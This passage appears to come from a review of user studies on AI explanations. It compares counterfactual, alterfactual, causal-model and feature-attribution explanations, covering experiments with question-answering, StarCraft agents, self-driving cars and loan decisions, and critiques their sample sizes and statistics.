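A counterfactual image can show what the important part would have to look like for the model to decide differently, which a heatmap does not. Mertes, Karle and colleagues (2022), in *Alterfactual Explanations*, mention an earlier study in which counterfactuals gave medical non-experts a better mental model than feature attributions did. This is the clearest result in favour of counterfactuals in a direct comparison, though the use of images may partly explain it.

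Alipour, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Users' Mental Model with Attention-directed Counterfactual Edits*, studied an AI that answers questions about photographs. Their program removed an object from a photograph, filled in the background and showed people how the AI answered the same question about the new picture. In a photograph of a tennis match, it might remove the racket and ask again which sport was being played. These are counterfactuals in a looser sense than elsewhere, because the program showed the result whether or not the answer had changed.

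In the first experiment, people saw two such edits and predicted whether removing a third object would change the answer. They were right 67% of the time, compared with 61% for people who saw no edits. Those figures give equal weight to cases where the answer changed and cases where it didn't.

In the second experiment, people had the harder task of predicting whether the AI would answer the same question correctly about a different photograph. The experiment also had a better control group, which saw two unrelated photographs and questions with the AI's answers. Researchers need such a group to tell whether counterfactuals help because they are counterfactuals or because any two extra examples help.

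| What people saw | AI was right | AI was wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra examples | 70.4% | 45.6% | 58.0% |
| Two random examples | 78.3% | 46.3% | 62.3% |
| Edits where people tend to look | 73.1% | 54.5% | 63.8% |
| Edits where the AI's attention was | 77.2% | 42.8% | 60.0% |
| Real photographs with a different answer | 85.9% | 43.8% | 64.9% |

Most of the improvement came from random examples, which added 4.3 points; the best counterfactuals added another 2.6. People who saw real alternative photographs had the best average, but the first two columns show that they got better at predicting the AI's successes and slightly worse at predicting its failures. Only the edits based on where people look made participants noticeably better at predicting failures, and that method needs human records of which parts of each picture matter. Edits that used the AI's own attention to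 choose what to remove didn't help significantly.

### Changing what doesn't matter

A counterfactual explanation can't show that the features it leaves unchanged are irrelevant, so Mertes and colleagues proposed the alterfactual explanation. It changes the irrelevant features as much as possible and shows that the decision stays the same. *Relevant Irrelevance* (2024) used alterfactual images to explain a model that judges whether people are wearing masks correctly. These images could alter the whole face except for the mask.

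Mertes and colleagues tested the idea on 113 people with an imaginary AI that detects forged historical documents. The AI called a document a forgery if it had 50 words or fewer, or if it had 51 to 150 words on light or medium-coloured parchment. The year had no effect on the decision. For a document of 40 words on dark parchment, the counterfactual had 51 words. The alterfactual still had 40 words, but the parchment was light and the date was AD 200 instead of 150 BC.

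People predicted the AI's decision for eight documents, seeing their group's explanations, if any, but not the decision. They then rated how relevant each feature was. The groups didn't differ reliably in their predictions, but people shown alterfactuals judged the features' relevance better than people shown counterfactuals, both, or neither. Most of their advantage came from judging parchment colour, which matters for some documents and not for others. The researchers suspect that people shown both kinds of explanation had too much to take in.

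These results are less reliable than a total of 113 participants suggests. The researchers moved anyone who never opened an explanation into the group without explanations, which undid part of the random assignment. One of their statistical tests implies that only 45 people were left across the three explanation groups, or about 15 in each. The figures for the prediction test are also inconsistent. The paper gives a 22% probability of seeing such differences by chance, but the test statistic printed beside it corresponds to about 5%. There may have been a difference in prediction that the study didn't detect.

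Even so, it is plausible that the two measures would give different results. Someone can learn that the year is irrelevant without learning that the limit is 50 words, and knowing the limit helps more on the prediction test.

### Why "no difference" doesn't mean "equally good"

The table sets out what each experiment compared and how many people it had.

| Study | People | Comparison | Test | Result |
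|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and Bansal | 32 | Five methods, before and after explanations | Forward and counterfactual simulation | LIME +11 points on personal records; no reliable gain from Decision Boundary |
| Röber and colleagues | 236 | None, SHAP, point and interval counterfactuals | Predicting the AI's house price | No reliable difference |
| Chen and colleagues | 80 | None, LIME, SHAP, additive model | Direction of a change in output | LIME 69%, none 49%, SHAP 41% |
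| Bin Rawshan and colleagues, *CoAX* | 335 | None, importance, attribution | Forward simulation | 84–95% with attributions in view, 57–80% after they were gone |
| Baer and colleagues | 200 | Heatmaps of four levels of accuracy | Forward simulation | From 69% down to 52.5% |
| Alipour and colleagues | About 24,900 predictions | None, random examples, three kinds of counterfactual | Whether the AI would be right | 58% with none, 62% with random examples, 60–65% with counterfactuals |
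| Mertes and colleagues | 113 | None, counterfactual, alterfactual, both | Predicting decisions | No reliable difference |

Only the experiments in the first two rows compare counterfactuals with attributions, and neither found a difference. They could have missed a real difference for several reasons.

The simplest explanation is that the experiments had too few people. Baer and colleagues calculated that 50 people in each group would give them an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 8.6 percentage points. Detecting a gap half that size takes four times as many people, or 200 in each group. Even these numbers are too low, because scores in their best group varied more than they had assumed. The house-price experiment had about 59 people per group. If counterfactuals were 4 points better or worse than attributions, experiments of this size would usually miss the difference.

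To show that two explanations are about equally good, researchers must rule out a gap large enough to matter. Baer and colleagues did this for their two worst heatmaps. They decided in advance that a loss of 10 points would matter, and their data ruled out a loss that large between the 70% and 55% levels. Neither Hase and Bansal nor Röber and colleagues reported a comparable test for counterfactuals and attributions.

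A task can also be so hard that hardly anyone learns how the AI works, in which case every group will get similar scores however good its explanations are. In the house-price experiment, people had to work out how a random forest combined ten features after seeing 20 houses. The task took about 25 minutes and paid £1.50, and the researchers acknowledge that its length and difficulty may have led to careless answers. The opposite problem arises when the explanation gives the answer away, as the attribution bars did for the forest data. A useful test has to avoid both problems and give people enough practice for some of them to succeed.

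Finally, counterfactuals and attributions contain different information. Hase and Bansal's students saw several weights and the model's predicted probability with LIME, and one path to the other answer with Decision Boundary. If one group does better, the reason may be the amount of information rather than its form. The Dublin teams could reduce this problem by writing two sentences about the same feature, but nobody can do that with a SHAP chart and a counterfactual.

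The choice of test questions can therefore determine which explanation scores better. A fair comparison would ask both groups some questions that suit the counterfactual, some that suit the attribution and some that neither answers directly, and would report the scores for each kind separately, which neither of the two direct comparisons did.

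## Explanations built from a causal model of an agent's task

Participants in the experiments so far mostly answered questions about single decisions. An agent that plays a game or drives a car makes a long series of decisions, and it often takes one action only because that makes another possible later. Feature attributions score the inputs at one moment, so they leave out those later steps. A causal model of the task can include them, and a few teams have tested whether this helps people predict what an agent will do.

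### From an action to its goal

Many agents learn by reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) explained the decisions of one such agent, which played a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build a base, raise an army and attack each other. The agent had four actions: build a supply depot, build a barracks, train marines, or attack.

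Their action influence model is a structural causal model with an action on each arrow. The variables are quantities in the game, such as the number of workers, depots, barracks and army units. An arrow labeled "train marines" runs from barracks to army units, because barracks add to the army only when the agent trains marines. The last arrows lead to destroyed enemy units and destroyed buildings, which the agent gets rewards for.

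The researchers supplied the arrows, and the program learned the equations while the agent trained. Each variable has a separate equation for each action that affects it. For the army, the equation might be

army units = a + b × depots + c × barracks

which applies only when the agent trains marines. The program records the game before and after each move and uses the record to adjust the equation for the action the agent has just taken.

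To answer "Why did you build a supply depot?", the program follows the arrows from that action to the rewards. More depots allow a larger army, and a larger army destroys more enemy units and buildings. If a chain is long, the program includes only its two ends in the explanation.

"Why didn't you build a barracks?" is harder to answer. In Madumal and colleagues' example, the agent has 12 workers, 1 depot, 2 barracks and 22 army units. The program uses the model to find a situation where building a barracks would have been the best choice, and gets the same numbers except for 3 depots instead of 1. It then explains only that difference: the agent preferred to build a depot, to have more depots, because its goal is to destroy more units and buildings. The explanation omits the number 3, so the user learns that depots mattered but not how many would have been enough.

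### An experiment with 120 people

Madumal and colleagues recruited 120 people on Mechanical Turk and divided them evenly into four groups. Participants watched five short clips of the agent playing. Those given explanations could ask as often as they liked why the agent had or hadn't taken an action. Everyone then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action. A correct prediction earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1, and a wrong prediction earned nothing.

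| Group | What people saw | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | The clips only | 8.5 |
| Relevant variable | A variable that the action was likely to increase | 9.0 |
| Causal | The chain from the action to the goal, with that part of the graph | 10.9 |
| Detailed causal | The same kind of chain, with the graph broken down into smaller actions | 10.2 |

Someone who always answered "I don't know" would have scored 8, so people without explanations had learned very little. If "I don't know" counts as wrong, the causal group got 68% right and the group without explanations got 53%. The causal group did reliably better than the no-explanation and relevant-variable groups, but the detailed causal group did not do reliably better than either.

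People also rated the causal explanations higher than the relevant-variable ones for completeness, satisfaction and sufficient detail, by 0.7 to 1 point on a five-point scale. But they did not reliably feel that they understood the agent better, and trust did not differ reliably between the groups. Madumal and colleagues suggest that people may need more interaction with the agent before they trust it, or that the agent wasn't a trustworthy player.

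Neither baseline was a feature attribution. The relevant-variable explanations followed a template from 2009, "action A is likely to increase relevant variable P". They gave no scores for the inputs that led to the action, and were closer to the first link of a causal chain. The experiment therefore shows that a whole chain helped more than something like its first link, but it did not test whether a chain helps more than a SHAP chart.

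### Goals and later steps

The causal group also received more information. Someone who reads that the agent's goal is to enlarge its army so it can destroy the enemy's base can guess that it will soon train marines and attack. A list of the agent's goals and usual next steps might have helped just as much, but no group received one.

The same team's follow-up, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), gives some idea of how much later steps matter. Thirty people first explained agents' behaviour in their own words, and they often mentioned a future action that the current one would allow. The team then added such actions to its explanations, so people might read that the agent was training marines "to enable the action attack". Ninety people tried three tasks, each with a different kind of explanation or none. They made four predictions per task. In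 the collaborative task, they chose their own next action to help the agent instead of predicting the agent's.

| Task | No explanation | Causal | Causal with the later action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight an enemy | 38% | 53% | 60% |
| Rescue a missing unit | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Build something with the agent | 46% | 50% | 81% |

The original causal explanations worked reliably better than no explanation in only the first task, and that result narrowly failed a second statistical test. The new explanations worked better than no explanation in all three tasks. In the collaborative task, they raised accuracy by 31 points over the original causal explanations, which were only 4 points better than no explanation. Telling people what an agent plans to do next greatly helps those who need to know how to assist it. However, the new explanations could also include a target number for a variable, such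 as 18 army units, and drew on a separate model of the agent's choices, so describing the later action may not account for all of the improvement.

The first experiment suggests that extra information doesn't automatically help. The group that saw the more detailed causal explanations scored slightly lower. People in the causal group who asked more questions didn't score reliably higher either, although 30 people are too few to rule out a modest effect.

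Information about goals could also account for the higher ratings. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2024) asked 54 people to explain what a car did in short animated videos, and 382 others to rate the explanations. The best predictor of a high rating was how much an explanation seemed to refer to the car's goals, desires or intentions. When people were asked for counterfactuals, their explanations were longer on average than the others but got lower ratings. However, the writers knew where the car was going and the raters did not, so the raters learned something new from an explanation that mentioned the destination.

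The claim that people understand causal explanations better because they think causally depends on whether the benefit comes from the causal form or the extra facts. To test it, researchers would have to give both groups the same goals and later steps and show the causal links to only one. The distinction may not matter to a designer, since a causal model is a practical way to find the extra facts.

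### Learning the graph from data

Drawing a graph by hand is impractical for a complicated task. Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, used a program to find the arrows from records of the agent's experience. The program draws an arrow from a current quantity to a quantity one step later if the first helps predict the second even when all the other current quantities and actions are known. A neural network then learns how strongly each arrow matters under each action. In a small test world with many misleading correlations, this method identified 99.3% of the causal dependencies correctly, compared with 90% for the network without the search for arrows. Yu and colleagues evaluated the graphs' accuracy and their use in training agents, but did not test whether the graphs helped people.

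Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, object that arrows tied to actions become trivial in games with many units. Attacking units always damage the enemy's base, so an arrow between the two adds little to what people can see by watching. Their program instead links strategic quantities, such as how many barracks and how many of each kind of soldier each side has. Experts still choose these quantities. For each pair, the program estimates how changing one would affect the other with the rest held fixed, and it keeps the arrow only if nearly all the estimates have the same sign.

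They tested the graphs on eight experienced players of strategy games. Each player answered different questions with and without the causal graph. Without it, they could look at SHAP values and earlier moments of the game. They got all eight answers right with the graph and four of eight without. This is a rare comparison between a causal-model explanation and a feature attribution, but it is tiny. If the two displays were equally useful, a gap this large would still occur by chance about 8% of the time. (The paper's appendix also describes the control display without mentioning SHAP, although one player compared the two.)

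The questions may also have favoured the graph. One asked which kind of friendly unit would be affected first if the enemy built more heavy soldiers, and the graph's arrows show this kind of relationship. Zhang and colleagues present the study as exploratory.

### Robots and self-driving cars

Other recent studies use a learned simulator instead of a graph. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) trained agents to make coffee in a game world, then moved, blocked or removed an object so that the agents failed or took a wasteful route. They used a second model, trained to work backwards from later states to earlier ones, to produce pictures of what the agent would have needed to see to act correctly.

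All 70 participants saw a video of the failure and four snapshots from it, and 37 of them also saw the generated pictures. Participants had to identify what had gone wrong by choosing from 16 combinations of an object and a change. Those who saw the pictures were right 65% of the time, compared with 27% for the others. The group with the pictures was also more satisfied, trusted the agent more and found the task less demanding.

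These are large gains, but people could get the answer by comparing each snapshot with the picture beside it. An ordinary photograph of the unaltered kitchen might have worked just as well. The test also asked people to diagnose a failure, so it doesn't show whether they could predict what the agent would do next. *ACTER* (2024) gave people a harder diagnosis, in which they had to connect several actions and situations. They saw simulated car crashes with counterfactual explanations, which described how different earlier actions could have changed the outcome. These explanations did not help non-experts diagnose or correct the failures.

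*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents a program that explains a self-driving car's decisions. The program goes back to a moment before the decision, simulates 100 ways events could have continued, and finds what most often accompanies the decision. A passenger who asks why the car changed lanes might learn that this would get them there sooner, because the vehicle ahead was slowing down. In a study of 200 people, participants rated these explanations at least as highly as the best human-written ones. Trust was slightly higher among people who were asked about it after reading explanations, but they had read both the program's and human-written ones, so the increase can't be credited to the program alone. The study did not test whether people could predict what the car would do.

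*Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (2024) used a better control than no explanation. Its control group read that the car had learned to drive from human experts, which doesn't explain the particular manoeuvre. This guards against the possibility that any explanation would change people's answers, but the groups still didn't receive equal information.

### When the causal graph is wrong

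A causal graph can be wrong about the task or about the agent. In StarCraft, more workers bring in more money, but the graph produced by Yu and colleagues' program had no arrow from workers to money. Yu and colleagues think the agent had built too few workers during training to reveal the connection. Because the agent learned partly from this causal model, the graph may well be right about what the agent relied on, but a new player who used it to learn the game would neglect workers.

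A hand-drawn graph can lead to the opposite error. The follow-up paper, *Distal Explanations*, acknowledges that Madumal and colleagues' equations describe the game, not how the agent chooses, so they explain why an action would be a good idea rather than why the agent took it. If an agent built depots for no good reason, the equations would still produce a sensible explanation about enlarging its army. The new method reduces this problem by training a small decision tree to imitate the agent and mentioning only causes that appear in both the tree and the causal chain. In StarCraft, the tree predicted 97% of the agent's actions, compared with 95% for the best version of the equations. In a task where a robot walks on two legs, the figures were 68% and 57%.

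Learned graphs can also contain false arrows. When Yu and colleagues left out the search for causes, their explanations included the claim that the number of supply depots naturally increases over time. Zhang and colleagues try to avoid such errors by including elapsed time as a variable, but their method still assumes that no important common cause is missing.

Even the choice of a statistical threshold changes the graph. When Zhang and colleagues raised the threshold from 90% to 95%, the arrow from the enemy's barracks to its heavy soldiers disappeared, although the game's rules let players produce heavy soldiers at barracks. At 99%, the two arrows between friendly heavy and ranged soldiers also disappeared. Zhang and colleagues had interpreted a similar pair of arrows in one game situation as a trade-off in what the agent produced, and one of their experts had at first thought that pair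 was contradictory. A user who sees only the finished graph cannot tell which arrows depend on the choice of threshold.

None of these experiments gave people a wrong causal graph to see whether they would notice. The closest evidence comes from other kinds of explanation, such as the inaccurate heatmaps that worsened people's predictions in Baer and colleagues' experiment. *What Did My Car Say?* (2024) gave people faulty explanations from a self-driving car. Participants rated the accuracy of the explanations as more important than the car's driving ability in deciding whether to rely on it. They may have been thinking about the errors because the study had drawn attention to them.

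## Effects on decisions, trust and the feeling of understanding

A loan officer who uses an AI at work sees its recommendation, usually with an explanation, and decides whether to follow it. She rarely has to predict what the AI will recommend. Many experiments copy this situation, and they often measure only people's decisions, their trust in the AI or their opinion of the explanations. These outcomes matter in their own right, but they can improve without people understanding the AI any better. For example, an officer who trusts an AI because its explanations look thorough will decide well as long as the AI is right, even if she doesn't understand how it reaches its recommendations.

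### Decisions made with an AI's advice

Wang and Yin examined both understanding and trust in comparisons published in 2021 and 2022. They gave each person one of four explanations: feature importance, which shows how much each input mattered; feature contribution, which also shows the direction of its effect; the most similar past cases; or counterfactuals. The tasks were to predict whether a defendant would reoffend and to identify the type of forest on a patch of land, a subject few people know much about.

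Wang and Yin's study is one of the few that directly compare counterfactuals with attributions, and it also found no advantage for counterfactuals in tested understanding. *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions* (VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) reports that feature importance and counterfactuals improved tested understanding by similar amounts on the study's reoffending task. On the forest task, counterfactuals only made people feel that they understood more. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) adds that when people knew something about the subject, feature contribution met more of the study's goals than the other explanations did. Those goals were understanding the AI, noticing when it was unsure, and trusting it to the right degree.

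Cau and Spano ran their own experiment on decisions. They asked 288 people online to approve or refuse loan applications, each with eleven details about the applicant. One group had no AI. The other five saw the recommendation of a random forest, its confidence in that recommendation, and its 83% accuracy on earlier cases. Four of those five also got an explanation:

- a SHAP bar chart
- the three most similar past applications
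- a rule that nearly guarantees the model's answer
- three counterfactual versions of the application, with the changes highlighted

After eight practice cases with feedback, everyone decided eight more without it, and earned 12 pence for each correct decision.

Cau and Spano predicted that SHAP would lead to the most accurate decisions. The SHAP and counterfactual groups did somewhat better, but neither result met the strict 1% significance threshold they had set because they were testing several hypotheses. The p-values were 3.5% for SHAP and 1.5% for counterfactuals. The estimated benefits were similar, with the odds of a correct decision (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) about 40% higher with SHAP and 48% higher with counterfactuals than in the statistical model's reference group. Cau and Spano nevertheless report in the abstract that counterfactuals improved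 accuracy and that feature-based explanations did not, which makes two similar results look different.

A follow-up analysis separated the five applications on which the AI was right from the three on which it was wrong. Cau and Spano conclude that counterfactuals encouraged people to follow correct advice, but their coefficients seem to suggest that counterfactuals instead helped people reject bad advice. People with counterfactuals did about as well as the reference group when the AI was right, but their odds of a correct decision were about 2.4 times as high when it was wrong. Since there were only two possible decisions, anyone who decided correctly in those cases had to reject the AI's advice. Perhaps seeing three similar applications with the opposite result reminded people that the case was a close call.

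This effect would be valuable if it is real, but the researchers hadn't planned the analysis, and it depends on three applications, which only 15% to 28% of participants got right. The layout alone probably doesn't explain the result, because the group that saw similar past applications had almost the same display as the counterfactual group and showed no comparable effect.

The AI's stated confidence made a much bigger difference than any explanation. When it was high, the odds that people would follow the recommendation were 3.4 times as high as when it was low, and people found the decisions easier. People who said they enjoy hard thinking were no more accurate with explanations than those who didn't. Nobody had to predict the model's recommendations, so the experiment measured decisions and reliance but not understanding.

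Three years earlier, Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, compared even more kinds of explanation. They divided 286 people recruited on Mechanical Turk into eight groups. Participants read 14 short scenarios about imaginary people and answered a multiple-choice question on each, such as what the person would prefer or do next. A virtual agent suggested an answer each time and was wrong five times. The researchers, not a real AI, wrote the suggestions and explanations, including explanations that supported the wrong suggestions.

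One group read counterfactuals, which named the second most likely answer and described how the scenario would have to change to make it the most likely. Another saw a relevance score for each feature. A third read a sentence that named the most relevant feature, much like a causal statement. The groups didn't differ reliably in how many questions they got right, how often they followed the agent or how long they took. With about 36 people in each group, the experiment could have missed moderate differences. It also couldn't test whether people understood the AI, because no model produced the suggestions and the instructions told participants that a different agent was answering each time.

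### The most an explanation could add

An explanation may fail to improve people's decisions because they didn't use it or because it gave them no additional useful information. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) show how to calculate how much the decisions could have improved. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows how often each set of facts goes with each outcome and always chooses the action with the best expected score.

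Suppose that 60 of every 100 loan applicants would repay, and that each correct decision scores one point. An ideal decision-maker who knew only this would approve everyone and be right 60% of the time. Suppose she would be right 80% of the time if she could also read the application forms. The value of the forms is then

Δ = R(X) − R(∅) = 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20

where R(X) is her average score with the facts X, and R(∅) is her score without them.

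An explanation can't raise her score above 80%. The program works it out from the form and the model's output, which itself comes from the form, so it gives her no new information about the applicant. An explanation can help real people only because they don't make full use of the form.

The next step is to find out how much of that information people already use. Suppose a loan officer with no explanations approves 60 of the 100 applicants, of whom 45 repay, and refuses 40, of whom 25 would have defaulted. She is right 70 times. An ideal decision-maker who saw only the officer's decisions could do no better than copy them, so the remaining room for improvement is

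R(X) − R(A) = 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10

where A stands for the officer's decisions. The last step is an ordinary experiment in which some officers get explanations and others don't. If the explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 74%, they have closed 40% of the gap. If the gap had been only one point to begin with, a failure to find any improvement would reveal very little about the explanations.

This limit assumes that the officer knows only what is on the form. If she has met the applicants, her decisions may draw on information that isn't on the form, and the calculation has to include it.

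The gap is the same for every explanation, so it can't show whether SHAP or a counterfactual is better. To compare explanations, Guo and colleagues calculate how well the ideal decision-maker could do with the explanation alone. They tested this on hospital records and chest X-rays, using the decision of whether to perform a biopsy. A biopsy scored 1 if the patient had the disease and 0 otherwise, and doing nothing scored 0.5. Knowing the full facts added about 0.12 points per patient. The researchers compared LIME, SHAP, the most similar patient with the same prediction, and the most similar patient with a different one. They call the last a counterfactual example, although it is a real patient and not an altered version of the case.

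The two kinds of similar patient were more informative than LIME or SHAP, but all four explanations were worth much less than 0.12. They also added little to the doctors' own decisions, which the researchers reconstructed from radiology reports. But an explanation can be useful without being informative by itself. For example, a heatmap that reveals little about the disease may still draw a doctor's attention to the right part of the X-ray. Guo and colleagues therefore warn that the explanations may rank differently in practice.

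They also reanalysed two published experiments on people. In one, by Lai and Tan, participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake, and did poorly without explanations. LIME heatmaps raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, and examples of similar reviews raised it by 8. But heatmaps that highlighted random words raised it by 7. The information in LIME's scores therefore can't account for most of the gain, although it would have seemed to without the random heatmaps for comparison. Highlighting of any kind may have made people read more carefully.

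In the other experiment, by Bansal and colleagues, people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive. They were already using nearly all the information the explanations could have given them. Explanations changed their accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. Guo and colleagues argue that a pilot study without explanations would have predicted this. Neither experiment included counterfactuals, so the reanalysis doesn't favour either causal explanations or feature attributions. But it helps explain why a meta-analysis they cite, which pooled 370 results on AI-assisted decisions, found no significant improvement from explanations.

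Participants in Cau and Spano's loan experiment were right about 52% of the time on average. Approving all eight applications would have been right 50% of the time, since half deserved approval, and always following the AI would have been right 62.5% of the time. Participants could have improved by at least ten percentage points, so a lack of room for improvement can't explain why no explanation reliably helped them.

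### What people like and what they think they understand

In the Dublin experiments, people rated counterfactuals higher than causal statements, but counterfactuals did not help them predict the app's decisions any better. Results are less consistent when people rate counterfactuals against feature attributions. Silva and colleagues asked participants to rate 30 statements, such as "I understood the agent's reasoning", on a seven-point scale, for a total score between 30 and 210. They measured trust with a separate questionnaire.

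| Explanation | Rated understanding | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 177 | 64.7 |
| Similar past cases | 172 | 66.2 |
| Sentence naming the main feature | 170 | 63.5 |
| Feature importance | 167 | 61.8 |
| Percentage of experts choosing each answer | 166 | 60.5 |
| Decision tree | 164 | 61.0 |
| No explanation | 158 | 63.1 |
| Probability of each answer | 145 | 61.3 |

Counterfactuals had the highest average score for understanding, but they scored reliably higher than only no explanation and the table of probabilities. Their lead over feature importance could easily be due to chance. None of the differences in trust were reliable.

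The score of 158 for the group that saw no explanations casts doubt on the questionnaire, since answering "neutral" throughout would give 120. On average, people in this group agreed that the explanations were clear and that they could follow the agent's reasoning. They may have been rating the suggestions, or the whole experience. The agent had no reasoning to follow in any group, because the researchers had made it up. People who gave higher ratings did answer slightly more questions correctly, but the correlation was only 0.15, so ratings accounted for about 2% of the variation in accuracy.

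Cau and Spano's participants, by contrast, found counterfactuals harder to understand than SHAP charts. The results probably differ because the two teams presented counterfactuals very differently. Silva and colleagues used a sentence, while Cau and Spano used a table that showed three altered applications, each with eleven entries, next to the original. Some participants liked going through different scenarios, but as many found the table unclear or hard to trust. The SHAP charts also drew criticism, including from ten people who wanted to know more about where the weights came from.

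How much people like an explanation also depends on the news it accompanies. In *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021) asked people to choose between pairs of explanations, a method from market research. Each pair contained a counterfactual and a ranking of the most important features. The explanations also varied in length (three or six features) and in detail (a particular website, for instance, or "sports websites").

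In the first study, 216 people considered explanations for an online advertisement and for a refused loan. For the advertisement, they preferred a ranking of the features that favoured showing it. The estimates imply that a typical person would choose this ranking over a counterfactual about three times in four, other things being equal. For the refused loan, the study found no reliable difference.

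The second study, with 960 people, also included approved loans. After an approval, people again preferred rankings, and the estimates imply that they would choose one listing features on both sides over a counterfactual more than four times in five. After a refusal, the difference disappeared again. This makes sense, because a counterfactual tells a refused applicant how she could have got the loan and an approved applicant how she could have lost it. But even refused applicants didn't reliably prefer counterfactuals to rankings.

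Participants generally preferred six features to three, which seems to conflict with Miller's view that people expect only one or two causes. But they were choosing on behalf of fictional customers, and Ramon and colleagues did not test whether anyone understood the explanations. People may like a longer list because it looks more complete.

People's sense of understanding sometimes matches their test scores. VanNostrand and colleagues showed 252 people counterfactuals for refused loans, some giving a single figure and others a range. People who saw ranges did better on twelve questions relevant to recourse, felt they understood more and were more confident in their answers. Whether the explanations used numbers, sentences or pictures made no reliable difference to understanding. Participants who felt they understood more also tended to score higher.

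In this experiment the ranges gave people more information in the same form, so their scores and their feeling of understanding had the same reason to rise. The two are more likely to diverge when the explanations take different forms. VanNostrand and colleagues mention a study by Cheng and colleagues in which feature-importance bars helped people predict a college admissions model without making them feel that they understood it better. On Wang and Yin's forest task, counterfactuals made people feel that they understood the model better without helping them predict it. A designer could reasonably use people's ratings of their own understanding to choose between two layouts of one explanation, but those ratings are poor evidence that counterfactuals teach people more than attributions.

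### Conclusions the explanation doesn't support

People may read more into an explanation than it contains, which is another reason to distrust the feeling of understanding. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 200 people in the United Kingdom, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. The models predicted whether someone had a high or low risk of a chronic disease, and were simple enough for the researchers to be sure that every explanation was correct.

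Each participant saw four kinds of explanation, each for a different disease and person. One was a bar chart of how much the model relied on each feature overall. Another was a map of how the prediction changed as two features varied. A third was a counterfactual: for example, the model would have put a high-risk person at low risk if their glucose level had been 150 and their body mass index (BMI) 30. The last was the model itself, as equations or a decision tree.

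For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation contained the answer to one. The other was related but went beyond the explanation, so the right answer was "cannot infer". For instance, the bar chart showed that BMI mattered but not whether a higher BMI would raise or lower the risk. The counterfactual showed that changing glucose and BMI together would alter the prediction, but not that these were the most important features.

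When the explanation contained the answer, people answered correctly 85% of the time with the map, 68% with the bar chart, 53% with the counterfactual and 50% with the full model. Guessing would have given the right answer a third of the time. People did better with the bar chart than with the counterfactual, even though the counterfactual was a single plain sentence.

The order changed for statements that went beyond the explanation. People did best with counterfactuals, but only 39% realised that they couldn't infer the answer. They did reliably worse with the other three explanations. Many people therefore do seem to make the mistake of assuming that the features in a counterfactual are the main reasons for the decision. More people drew an unsupported conclusion from the bar chart than from the counterfactual, and those who did were more confident than those who recognised the chart's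 limits. The bar chart was also one of the two explanations that people found easiest to understand.

Xuan and colleagues conclude that the explanations people find easiest are also the most likely to mislead them. That may be true, but confusion could also account for the results for counterfactuals. Someone confused by an explanation may choose "cannot infer" both for a statement the explanation answers, where that choice is wrong, and for one it doesn't, where it is right. If counterfactuals confused more people, they would lower scores on the first kind of statement and raise them on the second, as happened here. Xuan and colleagues checked that less confident participants didn't choose "cannot infer" much more often than others, but they didn't report the same check for each kind of explanation.

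The statements also differed between explanations, so some may have been harder. And the bar chart described the whole model, whereas a SHAP or LIME chart describes one decision and usually shows whether each feature counted for or against it. A SHAP chart would have prevented one of the misreadings in this study, about which way a feature had pushed the prediction, but people could still have assumed that increasing the feature further would push the prediction the same way. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this assumption isn't safe.

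### Why persuasion is not understanding

According to Byrne's account of her team's research, one clear advantage of counterfactuals over causal statements is that they are better at changing people's minds. In the experiments about a disease that threatens 600 people, a counterfactual about earlier cases led more people to switch from their own choice of programme to the AI's, while a matching causal statement didn't seem to.

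It made little difference whether the counterfactual described a better or worse outcome. Byrne suggests that people who choose to save 200 lives for certain may not have thought about the 400 who will die, and that a counterfactual prompts them to consider the other side of the choice. If so, the counterfactual improves their understanding of the problem. But it doesn't explain how the AI reached its recommendation and wouldn't help them predict what the AI would recommend for a different disease.

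A change of mind also doesn't show that someone has seen which programme is better. Byrne describes two versions of the problem, which offer the same programmes in different words. When the wording is about lives saved, most people prefer the certain outcome, and the AI recommends the gamble. When it is about lives lost, most people prefer the gamble, and the AI recommends the certain outcome. An explanation that persuaded people in both versions would move some of them towards the gamble and others away from it, so it couldn't be leading everyone to the better choice.

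The two explanations also differ in content. The causal statement is that earlier outcomes were good because the AI's programme was chosen, which leaves open whether the other programme would have worked just as well. The counterfactual is that the other programme, which the person prefers, would have been worse, so anyone who believes it has a good reason to switch. The experiments therefore don't show whether people responded to the counterfactual form or to this extra claim. A fairer test would use a causal statement with the same comparison, such as "outcomes were better than under the other programme because we chose this one".

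People may not have good reason to believe the claim, because nobody can observe how an earlier outbreak would have gone under a programme that the authorities didn't choose. A company could attach the same sentence to a poor recommendation, just as Silva and colleagues wrote plausible explanations for wrong answers. If an explanation persuades people whether or not the AI is right, they rely on the AI more, and their decisions get worse whenever it is less accurate than they are.

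Better understanding doesn't guarantee better decisions. VanNostrand and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people who saw how much a model relied on each feature predicted its behaviour more accurately but were worse at noticing its mistakes. The amount of information may have made them miss an obviously unusual case, or seeing how the model worked may have made them less critical.

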